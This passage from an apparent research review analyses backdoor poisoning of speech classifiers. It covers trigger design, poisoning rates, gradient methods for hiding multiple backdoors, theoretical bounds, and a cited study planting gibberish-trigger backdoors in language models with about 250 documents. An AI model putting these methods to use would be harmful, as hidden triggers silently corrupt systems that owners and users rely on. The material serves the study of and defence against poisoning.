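A single backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 0.03 or 0.04 points. As more were added, clean accuracy fell at every step in both series, so the decline is unlikely to be chance. It was still small, at about one point when a sixth of the training recordings carried wrong labels. Attack success fell much more, which suggests that triggers interfere with one another before they seriously disturb the normal task. Between 20 and 50 triggers, clean accuracy fell even though the poisoning rate stayed the same, so the number of triggers seems to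 affect accuracy on its own.

Attackers who control training can try to reduce this interference. For each task, training computes a gradient, the direction in weight space that increases that task's penalty fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Two tasks conflict when a step that lowers one task's penalty raises the other's.

Yao and colleagues used a speech language model, which generates speech that imitates a reference recording, to re-speak ordinary recordings in a different voice or emotion. Those voices and emotions were the triggers. Their balancing algorithm, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, looks for the weighted blend of the task gradients with the smallest length. In its standard form:

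$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla \ell_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,\ \ \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Here ℓ*ᵢ* is the penalty for task *i*, and one of the tasks is ordinary recognition. A short enough step against the smallest blend reduces every penalty at once, unless that blend is zero, in which case no small step can.

The algorithm worked with five triggers as well as with three. With five, it reduced the average change in clean accuracy across four keyword recognisers from 1.3 points to 0.7 and raised average attack success from 97.5% to 99.7%. On two speaker recognition models, it reduced the change in clean accuracy from about 1.2 points to 0.7. In Yao and colleagues' own test, a single voice-conversion trigger changed keyword accuracy by 0.6 points, so four additional backdoors had almost no further effect on clean accuracy.

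A year later, an overlapping team tried a different method. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) changed the speaker's voice in only part of each recording and gave each new voice its own target word. They reasoned that backdoor tasks tend to conflict with the normal task because poisoned recordings are hard to distinguish from clean ones. This is a problem for the argument about unused sounds. Triggers designed to escape detection are close to ordinary speech, where that argument gives the least reason to expect clean accuracy to hold.

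Their remedy compares each backdoor's gradient *g* with the gradient *c* of the normal task. If the two point in opposing directions (*g* · *c* < 0), it removes the part of *g* that opposes *c*:

$$g \;\leftarrow\; g - \frac{g \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\, c$$

For example, if *c* is (1, 0) and *g* is (−1, 2), *g* becomes (0, 2). The backdoor can still change the weights, but a small enough step no longer raises the normal task's penalty on the recordings used to compute it. The other part of the method, meta-learning, alternates ordinary training with backdoor training and checks progress on separate recordings, so that the model can learn new backdoors from fewer examples.

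In *Pmeta-TLA*, average attack success with five backdoors over four keyword recognisers was 97.0% with ordinary training, 99.1% with the gradient correction and 99.2% with both parts of the method. This shows that competing backdoors can all work, but the results tables leave out clean accuracy before and after poisoning, so the paper provides little evidence that the backdoors barely reduced it.

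### Selective reporting and chance

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from researchers who were trying to show that their attacks work and who chose which settings to report. Yao and colleagues and *Pmeta-TLA* both list the number of poisoned recordings that gave each attack its best success rate, so clean accuracy played no part in choosing that number. Summaries can also understate the losses. Xin and colleagues claim in their abstract that their attack achieves high success "without compromising model performance on benign samples", although rain lowered their recurrent network's clean accuracy by 2.2 points. In the emotion recognition study, Huang and colleagues conclude that their attack generally preserves normal behaviour, although one encoder lost 9.5 points on the JL Corpus.

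Easy datasets are another problem. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, unpoisoned speaker identification models already score about 99.6%, so a backdoor may barely lower their accuracy. Image researchers also often rely on easy datasets. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, finds that 73% of the defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, warn that differing settings and poor reproducibility have led to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions in backdoor research.

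Few of these papers report how much clean accuracy varies between training runs. One exception is Koffas and colleagues, who trained each model 15 times and reported a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.2 points in the accuracy of their unpoisoned networks. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, chance alone can separate one clean and one poisoned model by 1.4 points (the 95% range). Averaging 15 runs of each shrinks that range to about 0.4 points. The gains and most of the losses in the first table above are too small to distinguish from chance on their own.

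When Ye and colleagues changed only the target speaker in their speed attack, with the pitch kept, RawNet3's clean accuracy on VoxCeleb1 ranged from 90.44% to 91.63%. That spread of 1.2 percentage points is larger than any loss of clean accuracy in their main results. Lan and colleagues ran significance tests only on attack success.

Supporters of this view have two good replies. First, chance should produce gains about as often as losses, so a real loss of one or two points would show up as a consistent drop over many experiments. Lan and colleagues' 32 results show no such drop, though they can't rule out a loss of a tenth of a point. Second, a model's owner usually has one trained model and no unpoisoned version to compare it with. If it takes 15 training runs with poisoning and 15 without to find a loss, the owner won't notice it, so the attacker doesn't need the loss to be zero.

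### Where accuracy should stay flat

If this view is right, clean accuracy should stay level at the poisoning rates a real attacker could achieve, and fall only when poisoned examples start to displace clean ones. Most experiments that vary the poisoning rate are consistent with this. In the padding experiments, *Evil Operation* reports little change in clean accuracy or attack success between 2% and 10% once the attack was working. Ye and colleagues found that the poisoning rate had limited impact on clean accuracy at the lower rates they tried.

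Lan and colleagues' results also suggest at what poisoning rate clean accuracy stops holding steady. They varied the number of keywords while still poisoning 70% of the target word's recordings. With fewer keywords, the target word makes up more of the training set, so the overall poisoning rate is higher. The rates below assume that all words are equally common.

| English keywords | Poisoning rate | Change in clean accuracy | Persian keywords | Poisoning rate | Change in clean accuracy |
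|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | −0.44 points | 4 | 17.5% | −0.52 points |
| 10 | 7.0% | +0.09 | 6 | 11.7% | −0.28 |
| 15 | 4.7% | −0.01 | 8 | 8.8% | −0.05 |
| 20 | 3.5% | +0.03 | 10 | 7.0% | +0.10 |
| 25 | 2.8% | +0.10 | 12 | 5.8% | +0.13 |
| 30 | 2.3% | +0.11 | 14 | 5.0% | +0.05 |

Attack success was above 95% in every row. At poisoning rates below 9%, clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.05 points, but above 11% it fell every time. Each loss could be due to chance, but the pattern is the same in both languages. The losses came with the shortest word lists, which is evidence against the idea that harder tasks lose more accuracy. When Lan and colleagues poisoned nearly all of the target word's recordings, clean accuracy dropped sharply, which they attributed to the lack of clean examples of that word. Someone who contributes recordings to a large public collection would struggle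 to supply a tenth of it, so most realistic attacks of that kind fall in the range where clean accuracy barely changed.

The spare-capacity argument also implies that larger networks should lose less clean accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a thirty-word task, Koffas and colleagues found that a poisoning rate of 0.21% lowered the clean accuracy of their larger convolutional network, with about 6 million weights, from 95.14% to 93.52%. The smaller network, with under 300,000 weights, lost 0.11 points. The larger network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across poisoned runs, against 0.5 across clean runs, so a few poisoned runs may have failed badly while the rest lost little or nothing.

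## What theory says about when the two goals conflict

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define spare capacity precisely. They prove that a backdoor can leave clean performance intact if and only if the learner has spare capacity.

### Room for a second rule

The setting has two classes, such as the words "yes" and "stop". The analysis assumes that at least one rule available to the learner labels every ordinary input correctly, that each class makes up at least 2% of the data, and that the learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on its training set. The attacker adds poisoned examples to the clean ones without replacing any. Each poisoned example is an input from outside the target class, with the trigger applied and the target label attached. The trigger must not change the input's true class, so a "yes" with rain in the background still counts as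 a "yes".

The memorization capacity is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of inputs that the learner could label in any way while still agreeing with the correct rule on ordinary data with probability 1. This is the number of irrelevant facts the learner could memorize without changing its answers on the data it is meant to handle.

For a backdoor, the group that matters is the set of all "yes" recordings with the trigger added. If the learner can memorise at least one group of this kind, an attack exists, and the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

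$$m \;\sim\; \frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here *V* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the learner's set of rules is. The attacker tolerates the backdoor failing on a share ε of triggered inputs, and a probability δ that the whole attack fails. Some rule fits the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly, so the learner will find a rule with no training errors. With enough examples of each kind, such a rule also makes few errors on new inputs. If the capacity is zero, however, any rule that implements the backdoor must get some ordinary inputs wrong, so no attack can reach the goal.

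The size of the clean training set doesn't appear in the formula, so an attack can work at a vanishingly small poisoning rate if there are enough poisoned examples. Clean accuracy likewise depends on the number of clean examples, not their share of the total.

The capacity depends heavily on the data. Suppose a linear classifier takes *d* numbers as input, but ordinary data vary in only *s* independent directions. The capacity is then at least *d* − *s*. Since a capacity of *k* allows *k* backdoors at once, the classifier can hold at least one backdoor for each unused direction. If the data instead fill a region with no gaps, and the boundary between the classes has to pass through a fixed point, the capacity is zero, because tilting the boundary by any amount would change the answer on some ordinary data.

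The two experiments with a 21 kHz tone come close to these extremes. Koffas and colleagues' tone lay in a frequency range absent from the original speech, and their backdoor caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy. Xin and colleagues' recordings lost most of the tone, so a "yes" with the trigger was almost the same as a "yes" without it. No rule can label the two differently without making mistakes on ordinary speech.

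The theorem shows whether the two goals conflict, but not by how much. It also assumes that a perfect rule is available, which is reasonable for recognizing ten clearly spoken words but not for recognizing emotion, where the unpoisoned models of Huang and colleagues averaged 87% accuracy.

### Where the triggered inputs land

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, 2023) put limits on the size of the loss. They also study two classes but don't need a perfect rule. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds the same trigger to it and gives it the target label, whatever its true class. They assume data in each class become sparser with distance from the class average, as in a bell curve.

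They measure error as the average gap between the probability that the model gives and the correct one. Let *r* be the poisoned model's error on data mixed in the same way as its training set. Let *h* be the share of clean data that lie far from their class average along the trigger's direction, where "far" means more than a quarter of the trigger's length. If the gap is a plain absolute difference and the trigger is long enough, their upper bounds become

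$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{r+h}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{triggered error} \le \frac{r+h}{\rho}$$

If *r* + *h* is 0.001 and the poisoning rate is 1%, clean error can't exceed 0.00101, but triggered error could be as high as 0.1. At 10%, the upper bounds are 0.0011 for clean error and 0.01 for triggered error. At 60%, they are 0.0025 and 0.0017, so clean error now has the weaker guarantee. The actual errors can be far below these bounds, and *r* itself may change with the poisoning rate.

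The lower bounds are better evidence of a trade-off. With enough training data *r* shrinks towards zero, and under the same measure of error, what remains is

$$\text{clean error} \gtrsim \rho\, g, \qquad \text{triggered error} \gtrsim (1-\rho)\, g$$

where *g* is the density of clean data at the trigger's distance from the class average. Raising the poisoning rate raises the minimum clean error and lowers the minimum triggered error, and extra training data can't remove either one. This is the closest that theory comes to the view that a stronger backdoor must cost accuracy. But both minimums are multiples of *g*, and the attacker can make *g* small by choosing a better trigger.

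Whether the two goals conflict depends on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. A larger trigger moves poisoned examples further from ordinary ones, which helps both clean accuracy and attack success. When Wang and colleagues doubled the brightness of a small patch on CIFAR-10 images, attack success rose from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%. Xin and colleagues' longer and louder rain triggers also raised attack success, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

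A trigger of fixed size works best when it points in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. Wang and colleagues simulated two bell-shaped classes with a variance of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. In the wide direction, a trigger of length 3 reaches 1.7 standard deviations from the class average, and about 8% of the class lies at least that far out. In the narrow direction, the same trigger reaches 4.2 standard deviations, and only about 2 in 100,000 examples lie that far out. They tested five angles at a poisoning rate of 20%, and error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the narrow direction. Clean error varied much less, so a poorly chosen direction mostly reduced the attack's success.

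The trigger's direction also determines how large it has to be. For bell-shaped data that vary in every direction, the trigger's length must provably grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training examples. This growth is slow. Going from a thousand examples to a million requires a trigger about 1.4 times as long, and even that increase is needed only because success is defined relative to a clean model that also improves with more data. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works, which fits the success of Koffas and colleagues' very short tones.

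These results apply when the poisoning rate stays fixed as the training set grows. Wang and colleagues do not determine what happens when the rate shrinks towards zero, the case that matters most for someone secretly adding recordings to a large public collection.

### A model with exact answers

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) work out when clean accuracy and attack success conflict in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each is a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in many dimensions), and the two clouds have the same shape but different centres. The attacker takes a fraction π of the +1 class, shifts those examples by a distance α in a fixed direction and relabels them −1. Only the +1 class is poisoned, so the overall poisoning rate is π/2.

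The signal strength *S* is the distance from either centre to the midpoint between them, in standard deviations of the variation within a class. Without poisoning, the best classifier has an accuracy of Φ(*S*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. The learner fits

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

by least squares to an unlimited supply of data and answers +1 when *f*(*x*) is positive. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is a single learned feature, which responds to inputs that lie far out in either direction along *u*. Seddik and Seddik compare a model with frozen features, where β is zero and only the linear part can adapt, with one that has learned its feature, where *u* lines up with the trigger. The second case is idealised. When they trained *u* along with everything else,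 it reached between 64% and 95% of the maximum alignment.

For a trigger of fixed strength, in both cases,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi(S) + O(\pi^2)$$

The last term is a change that shrinks at least as fast as the square of π, so halving a small amount of poison cuts the loss to about a quarter. The loss has no part directly proportional to π because poisoning moves the boundary slightly into the +1 class, which loses as much accuracy as the −1 class gains. With *S* = 2 and π = 1%, the +1 class loses about 0.13 percentage points and the −1 class gains about the same amount. Averaging over the classes hides this shift, but reporting accuracy for each class would show it, given enough test data.

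How strong the trigger must be depends on which features the model can use. In the following results, the trigger is orthogonal to the difference between the classes when distances are scaled by the variation within each class. Otherwise, even an unpoisoned model would react to the trigger.

With frozen features, the poisoned examples tilt the linear classifier towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input is itself shifted by α in that direction, so the total push towards the target label is proportional to πα². To keep the push constant as π shrinks, the attacker needs

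$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

With a learned feature, the poison gives the squared term a weight proportional to πα². A triggered input produces a squared response proportional to α², so the push is proportional to πα⁴, and

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be 10 times stronger if features are frozen and about 3.2 times stronger if they are learned.

When π is small, attack success cannot exceed Φ(*S* + 1/*S*), however strong the trigger. With *S* = 2, clean accuracy is about 97.7% and the limit on attack success is about 99.4%. The limit exists because least squares fits triggered examples to an output of exactly −1, and going beyond −1 does not reduce the loss, so ordinary variation between inputs still carries a few of them across the boundary. Since *S* + 1/*S* is always larger than *S*, attack success can exceed clean accuracy on any task.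 Many speech attacks show this pattern, including Xin and colleagues' rain trigger.

### From very little poison to a lot

The formula for clean accuracy applies to a fixed trigger and a small π. A real attacker would make up for less poison with a stronger trigger, or for a weak trigger with more poison. Seddik and Seddik also give exact weights for any π, which can be used to calculate both cases. The values below are for *S* = 2 and a trigger just strong enough for 90% attack success. Trigger strength is in standard deviations.

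| Poisoned share of the +1 class (π) | Overall poisoning rate | Trigger strength, frozen features | Trigger strength, learned feature | Clean accuracy, frozen features | Clean accuracy, learned feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 232 | 18.7 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 23 | 7.5 | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 7.5 | 5.9 | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 15% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 93.5% | 96.8% |

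At an overall poisoning rate of 0.5% or less, the loss of clean accuracy is at most about 0.1 points. At 15%, it is about 4 points with frozen features and about 1 point with a learned feature. The same model is consistent with both views, at different poisoning rates. It also gives a reason to expect networks that learn their own features to lose less accuracy than those that can only reweight fixed ones.

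Learned features have a large advantage in trigger strength when poison is scarce, but the advantage is gone by the last row. Between the first two rows, the required strength changes by a factor of 10 with frozen features, as the law predicts, but by only about 2.5 with learned features. The factor of 3.2 is accurate only when π is very small.

Seddik and Seddik's formula is consistent with Wang and colleagues on trigger direction, although the paper's text suggests otherwise. In the formula, the strength an attacker needs is proportional to the standard deviation of clean data along the trigger, so halving that spread halves the required strength. The text instead describes a trigger as needing less strength when it points in a direction where the data already vary a lot.

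Their experiments use a synthetic dataset and three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. In their main comparison, the points labelled as real data are sampled from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images' averages and variation, so the comparison can confirm the algebra but can't show that real images behave like Gaussian samples. They also trained a neural network in two ways, one that barely changes its features and one that learns them. The second needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

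A table of results for π between 1% and 5% fits the claim about clean accuracy, which never moved by more than a point within either kind of model. On the digits, however, clean accuracy was 97% with the learned feature and 85% without it, whereas under the theory both should equal Φ(*S*). The models therefore differed in more than their response to poison, which may partly explain the gap in attack success (97% against 15%) at π = 1% and the weakest trigger.

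### A fixed share or a fixed number

For a trigger of fixed strength, these laws require a fixed share of poisoned data, so an attacker would need more poisoned examples as the training set grows. Experiments on text suggest that the number needed may instead stay roughly constant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

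Seddik and Seddik's theory only partly explains this finding, although they present it as an explanation. The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models. By their laws, the trigger would have had to be 4.7 times stronger with frozen features, or 2.2 times stronger with learned ones, to offset this, but Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen it at all.

Manoj and Blum's formula is a better match in that it depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. But the number it gives rises with the flexibility of the learner, and a model with 13 billion parameters is presumably more flexible than one with 600 million. That number is sufficient but not necessarily the minimum, so a larger model could still need fewer.

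A single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor if it is extreme. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) take up the question that Wang and colleagues left open. Their attacker knows general facts about the training set, such as its size and largest values, but none of the individual examples. For a linear classifier and a trigger in a random direction, the strength the poisoned example needs to guarantee success grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. This guarantee covers the worst case, and much weaker examples worked in their tests on ordinary datasets.

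If the attacker knows a direction in which clean data have no component, the required strength no longer depends on the size of the training set. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier then splits into two independent parts, one for the ordinary task and one for the backdoor. The backdoor part has no effect on clean inputs, so the poisoned model gives exactly the same answers on them as an unpoisoned one. For neural networks, they prove that the backdoor works but not that clean answers stay the same, and they report a modest drop in accuracy in some tests.

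For speech, the evidence doesn't yet show whether a backdoor attack needs a fixed share of poisoned training examples or a fixed number. Cai and colleagues varied the amount of poison but kept the dataset the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together.

### How far the results reach speech

Most speech tasks have more than two classes, and many speech triggers, such as a change of pitch, speed or voice, alter each recording differently, whereas rain and tones add roughly the same sound to every recording. A calculation in *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) covers both multiple classes and triggers that vary between recordings, but it assumes an ideal learner that knows the exact probabilities in its training data.

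Let *p*(*x*) be how common a recording *x* is among ordinary recordings and *p̃*(*x*) how common it is among triggered ones. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that its correct label is the target. After training at a poisoning rate ρ, the ideal model gives the target label a probability of

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,q(x) + \rho\,\tilde{p}(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,\tilde{p}(x)}$$

If the correct label is some other word beyond any doubt, *q*(*x*) is zero, and the model answers with the target label only when

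$$\frac{\tilde{p}(x)}{p(x)} > \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the model gives a recording the target label only if that recording is more than 99 times as common among triggered recordings as among ordinary ones. This threshold falls to 19 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 1 at 50%, and two thirds at 60%.

The same inequality decides whether the attack works on a triggered recording and whether the model misclassifies an ordinary one, so the two goals conflict only over recordings that could be either. Suppose the trigger slows speech down, and a certain drawn-out "yes" is 20 times as common among triggered recordings as among ordinary ones. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ideal model still outputs "yes" for these recordings, so the attack fails on them and people who naturally talk that way get the right answer. At 5%, the attack works on them, and those speakers get the wrong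 answer. If ordinary speech never contains the trigger, no recording could be either, and the ideal model loses no clean accuracy at any poisoning rate below 100%.

Wang, Li and Wong used this reasoning to design image triggers that land where clean data are sparse. On CIFAR-10, their attack success was between 97.8% and 100% at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Clean accuracy was 91.1%, 90.6% and 91.3% respectively, with no sign of a decline as the rate rose.

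An ideal learner would have lost no clean accuracy in the emotion recognition experiments, because Huang and colleagues' trigger was a snippet of synthetic speech, which ordinary recordings in their datasets wouldn't contain. Their models lost 2.4 points on average at poisoning rates up to 60%, and accuracy collapsed as the rate neared 100%. Real models train on limited data, and some of those datasets were small. Seddik and Seddik's calculations also assume unlimited data, so they leave out the accuracy lost by having fewer clean examples to learn from. The upper bound from Wang and colleagues does account for this loss, since it gives the error that remains after training, *r*, two and a half times as much weight at a rate of 60% as it would without poisoning.

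Speech models also differ in how much they learn their own features. A keyword network trained from scratch learns its features, but a small classifier trained on top of a fixed self-supervised speech encoder is closer to the frozen case, where the exact calculations give larger losses. The theoretical models all concern label-flipping attacks, so they don't directly explain why clean accuracy stayed level or fell in Lan and colleagues' clean-label experiments.

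Theory mostly suggests that a backdoor barely reduces clean accuracy at poisoning rates of about 1% or less. Manoj and Blum's result suggests the same at higher rates, as long as the trigger uses spare capacity and enough clean recordings remain. When triggered and ordinary speech overlap, the lower bounds from Wang and colleagues point to some unavoidable loss at any fixed rate, though it shrinks as the rate or the overlap falls. For a trigger just strong enough to work 90% of the time, Seddik and Seddik's model predicts a negligible loss at a rate of 0.5% and a visible one by 15%. A much stronger trigger would remove most of the loss at 15%.

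## Whether wrong labels or the trigger cause the loss

A label-flipping attack can lower clean accuracy by removing correct examples, by adding wrong labels, and by using a trigger so close to ordinary speech that unaltered recordings activate the backdoor. Most experiments report only the combined loss of accuracy.

The type of attack determines which effects are possible:

| Type of attack | Removes correct examples | Adds wrong labels |
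|---|---|---|
| Label-flipping, replacing originals | Yes | Yes |
| Label-flipping, adding altered copies | No | Yes |
| Clean-label, altering recordings in place | Partly, because the label stays but the sound changes | No |
| Clean-label, adding altered copies | No | No |

A trigger that resembles ordinary speech can do damage in all four cases.

### Training with no correct labels

In the extreme case where Huang and colleagues labelled every training recording "angry", clean accuracy collapsed because there were no correct labels to learn from. It would have collapsed even if they had left the sound unchanged, so this result can't show how much the trigger reduces clean accuracy.

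Clean accuracy was still between 22% and 29%, which is harder to explain because it is well above the 10% expected with ten equally common emotions. If many of the test recordings were angry, models that always answered "angry" would score above 10%, but all four would have the same accuracy. Huang and colleagues stopped training when the loss on a validation set stopped improving, which may have been before the models settled on one answer. But without recordings labelled "happy", a model can't learn to recognise happy speech, however long it trains. Unless some emotions were much more common than others, the training data probably included some correctly labelled speech, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how it got there.

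### Wrong labels without a working trigger

Xin and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing the effect of wrong labels alone. Their study appeared in 2023, although the preprint is dated July 2026. They compared five triggers, each as long as the recording, at a poisoning rate of 5%. They used a ten-word keyword task and also trained a small convolutional network to identify 20 foods from eating sounds. They kept the original recordings, so the models lost no correct examples.

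The table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the attack success rate.

| Trigger | Eating sounds | Keywords, convolutional network | Keywords, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.62 (100%) | −0.14 (100%) | −2.96 (99.98%) |
| 21 kHz tone | −0.51 (99.79%) | −1.94 (14.58%) | −3.40 (2.45%) |
| Rain | −0.57 (99.79%) | −0.58 (99.22%) | −2.16 (97.74%) |
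| Whistle | +0.21 (99.19%) | +0.20 (99.94%) | −0.52 (99.97%) |
| Birdsong | −0.36 (96.78%) | +0.13 (99.38%) | −1.76 (96.13%) |

Most of the 21 kHz tone was missing from the keyword recordings, so the networks were trained on almost identical recordings of "yes" with two different labels. These wrong labels lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 1.94 points, but the whistle, with just as many wrong labels, caused no loss on that network. On the eating sounds, where the tone worked as a trigger, it lowered clean accuracy about as much as noise or rain did.

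An ideal learner would have ignored the wrong labels, because only about one "yes" in twenty was mislabelled. The convolutional network went through the data 300 times and probably memorised some of the wrong labels.

The control isn't perfect. Its 14.58% attack success rate is well above the roughly 1% expected from ordinary mistakes, so some trace of the tone probably survived. The paper is also inconsistent about sampling rates. Its data description gives 44.1 kHz for the keywords and 16 kHz for the eating sounds, but its results section attributes the tone's failure to the keywords' 16 kHz rate. The description probably swaps the two rates. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains* (Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) also gives 16 kHz for the keyword collection, and a 16 kHz rate for the eating sounds would not explain why the tone worked on them.

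The recurrent network's results are evidence against the idea that wrong labels without a detectable trigger cause the loss. Random noise worked almost perfectly as a trigger there, yet accuracy fell by 2.96 points, nearly as much as with the missing tone. However, this network's accuracy varies a lot between training runs. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues trained the same recurrent design repeatedly on ten keywords without poisoning, and its accuracy averaged 89.47% with a standard deviation of 1.41 points, compared with 0.36 points for their convolutional network.

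If the same spread applies to the earlier experiment, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points for the recurrent network and 0.5 for the convolutional one. The convolutional network's loss with the missing tone would then be nearly four standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance. The recurrent network's losses from the tone and the noise would be only 1.7 and 1.5 standard deviations. Xin and colleagues also measured all five recurrent losses against the same unpoisoned accuracy of 92.94%. If that figure came from a single unusually accurate run, every trigger would appear to lower accuracy.

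### The same number of wrong labels with different triggers

Xiong and colleagues compared seven attacks on speaker identification, all at a poisoning rate of 5%. They replaced the originals, so every model had the same share of wrong labels and lost the same share of correct examples. Only the triggers differed. Grouping their 21 backdoored models on VoxCeleb1 by attack success gives this pattern:

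| Attack success | Number of models | Average change in clean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 6 | −3.4 points | −7.9 to −0.5 |
| 80% to 95% | 4 | −1.4 | −3.4 to −0.4 |
| Above 95% | 11 | −0.2 | −2.2 to +1.5 |

The attacks with the lowest success rates lowered clean accuracy the most, the opposite of what a simple trade-off between the two predicts. On ECAPA-TDNN, a trigger that replaced part of each recording's phase (the timing of its sound waves) had 59.4% attack success and lowered clean accuracy from 75.1% to 67.2%. A trigger that combined a change of pitch with a short high-pitched sound had 99.9% attack success, and clean accuracy was 75.8%. This fits the idea that wrong labels do the most harm when the network can't use the trigger to tell mislabeled recordings from ordinary speech.

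Poor training could also produce part of this pattern, because a badly trained model recognises both speakers and triggers less well. The loss also depended on the architecture. RawNet3 lost at most about a point on VoxCeleb1, even with two triggers that worked only about 65% of the time.

The pattern disappears on LibriSpeech, where the unpoisoned models were between 98% and 100% accurate. A padding trigger on RawNet3 worked only 25.6% of the time, but clean accuracy was 99.12%, against 99.09% without poisoning. Across the five LibriSpeech models with attack success below 80%, clean accuracy changed by almost nothing on average. Xiong and colleagues also weakened their phase-shifting trigger in steps and trained a new ECAPA-TDNN model each time. Attack success fell to low levels, while clean accuracy stayed fairly stable. The models can apparently tell the voices in audiobook readings apart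 so easily that one wrong label in twenty does little harm, whether or not the trigger works.

### The same recordings with and without relabelling

Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues compared label-flipping and clean-label attacks with the same number of poisoned recordings. Their trigger was a 7 kHz tone lasting 20 to 80 milliseconds, placed at the beginning, middle or end of a keyword. They poisoned between 0.4% and 1.5% of the training recordings in tasks with ten and thirty words, and averaged clean accuracy over all the trigger settings. The figures below are for the largest number of poisoned recordings.

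| Task and network | No poisoning | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words, convolutional | 94.82% | 94.95% | 94.96% |
| 10 words, recurrent | 89.47% | 89.80% | 89.89% |
| 30 words, convolutional | 94.70% | 94.53% | 94.59% |
| 30 words, recurrent | 90.50% | 90.63% | 90.79% |

Across all 16 comparisons, including those with less poison, relabelling lowered clean accuracy by 0.02 points on average. The largest difference in either direction was 0.39 points, on a recurrent network.

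The clean-label attack failed on speech, while label-flipping often worked almost perfectly on the convolutional network. The comparison is therefore between working backdoors with wrong labels and failed ones with correct labels, and clean accuracy did not differ between them. At poisoning rates up to 1.5%, neither the wrong labels nor the working backdoor measurably reduced clean accuracy. In the same study's image and text experiments, average clean accuracy also stayed within about 0.6 points of that of the unpoisoned models under both kinds of attack.

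Its experiments on graphs, which represent data as nodes and the links between them, used much more poisoned data. In a triangle-counting task, the attacker relabelled 20% of the training examples. On a network called GraphSAGE, a fixed trigger reduced clean accuracy by 0.5 points, and a trigger adapted to each graph reduced it by 4.3. In a molecule-classification task with a poisoning rate of 15%, the adapted trigger reduced clean accuracy less than the fixed one did. The adapted trigger had the higher attack success in both tasks. The choice of trigger can therefore change the loss of clean accuracy when the number of wrong labels stays the same, but a trigger with higher attack success doesn't always cause a larger loss.

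### Clean-label attacks that work

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned recordings keep their correct labels, so the model can learn to classify a recording of "stop" from the word itself without learning the trigger. More successful attacks make the word harder for the model to recognise.

In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) used 30,043 short spoken commands and a model that extracted the action, object and location from each. They wanted a car horn to make the model interpret "activate" as "deactivate". They altered recordings of "deactivate" until a substitute model classified them as "activate", then added the horn and kept the correct label. This made the horn the clearest sign that the label should be "deactivate".

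They also tested whether the attacker's choice of recordings matters. They ranked the "deactivate" recordings by how hard they were for the substitute model to classify, because a recording that the model is already close to classifying as "activate" needs less alteration. The table gives attack success.

| Share of eligible recordings poisoned | Label-flipping | Clean-label, random choice | Clean-label, hardest recordings | Clean-label, easiest recordings |
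|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 1.8% | 80.8% | not reported |
| 2% | 99.5% | 0.8% | 84.3% | not reported |
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% | 35.1% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

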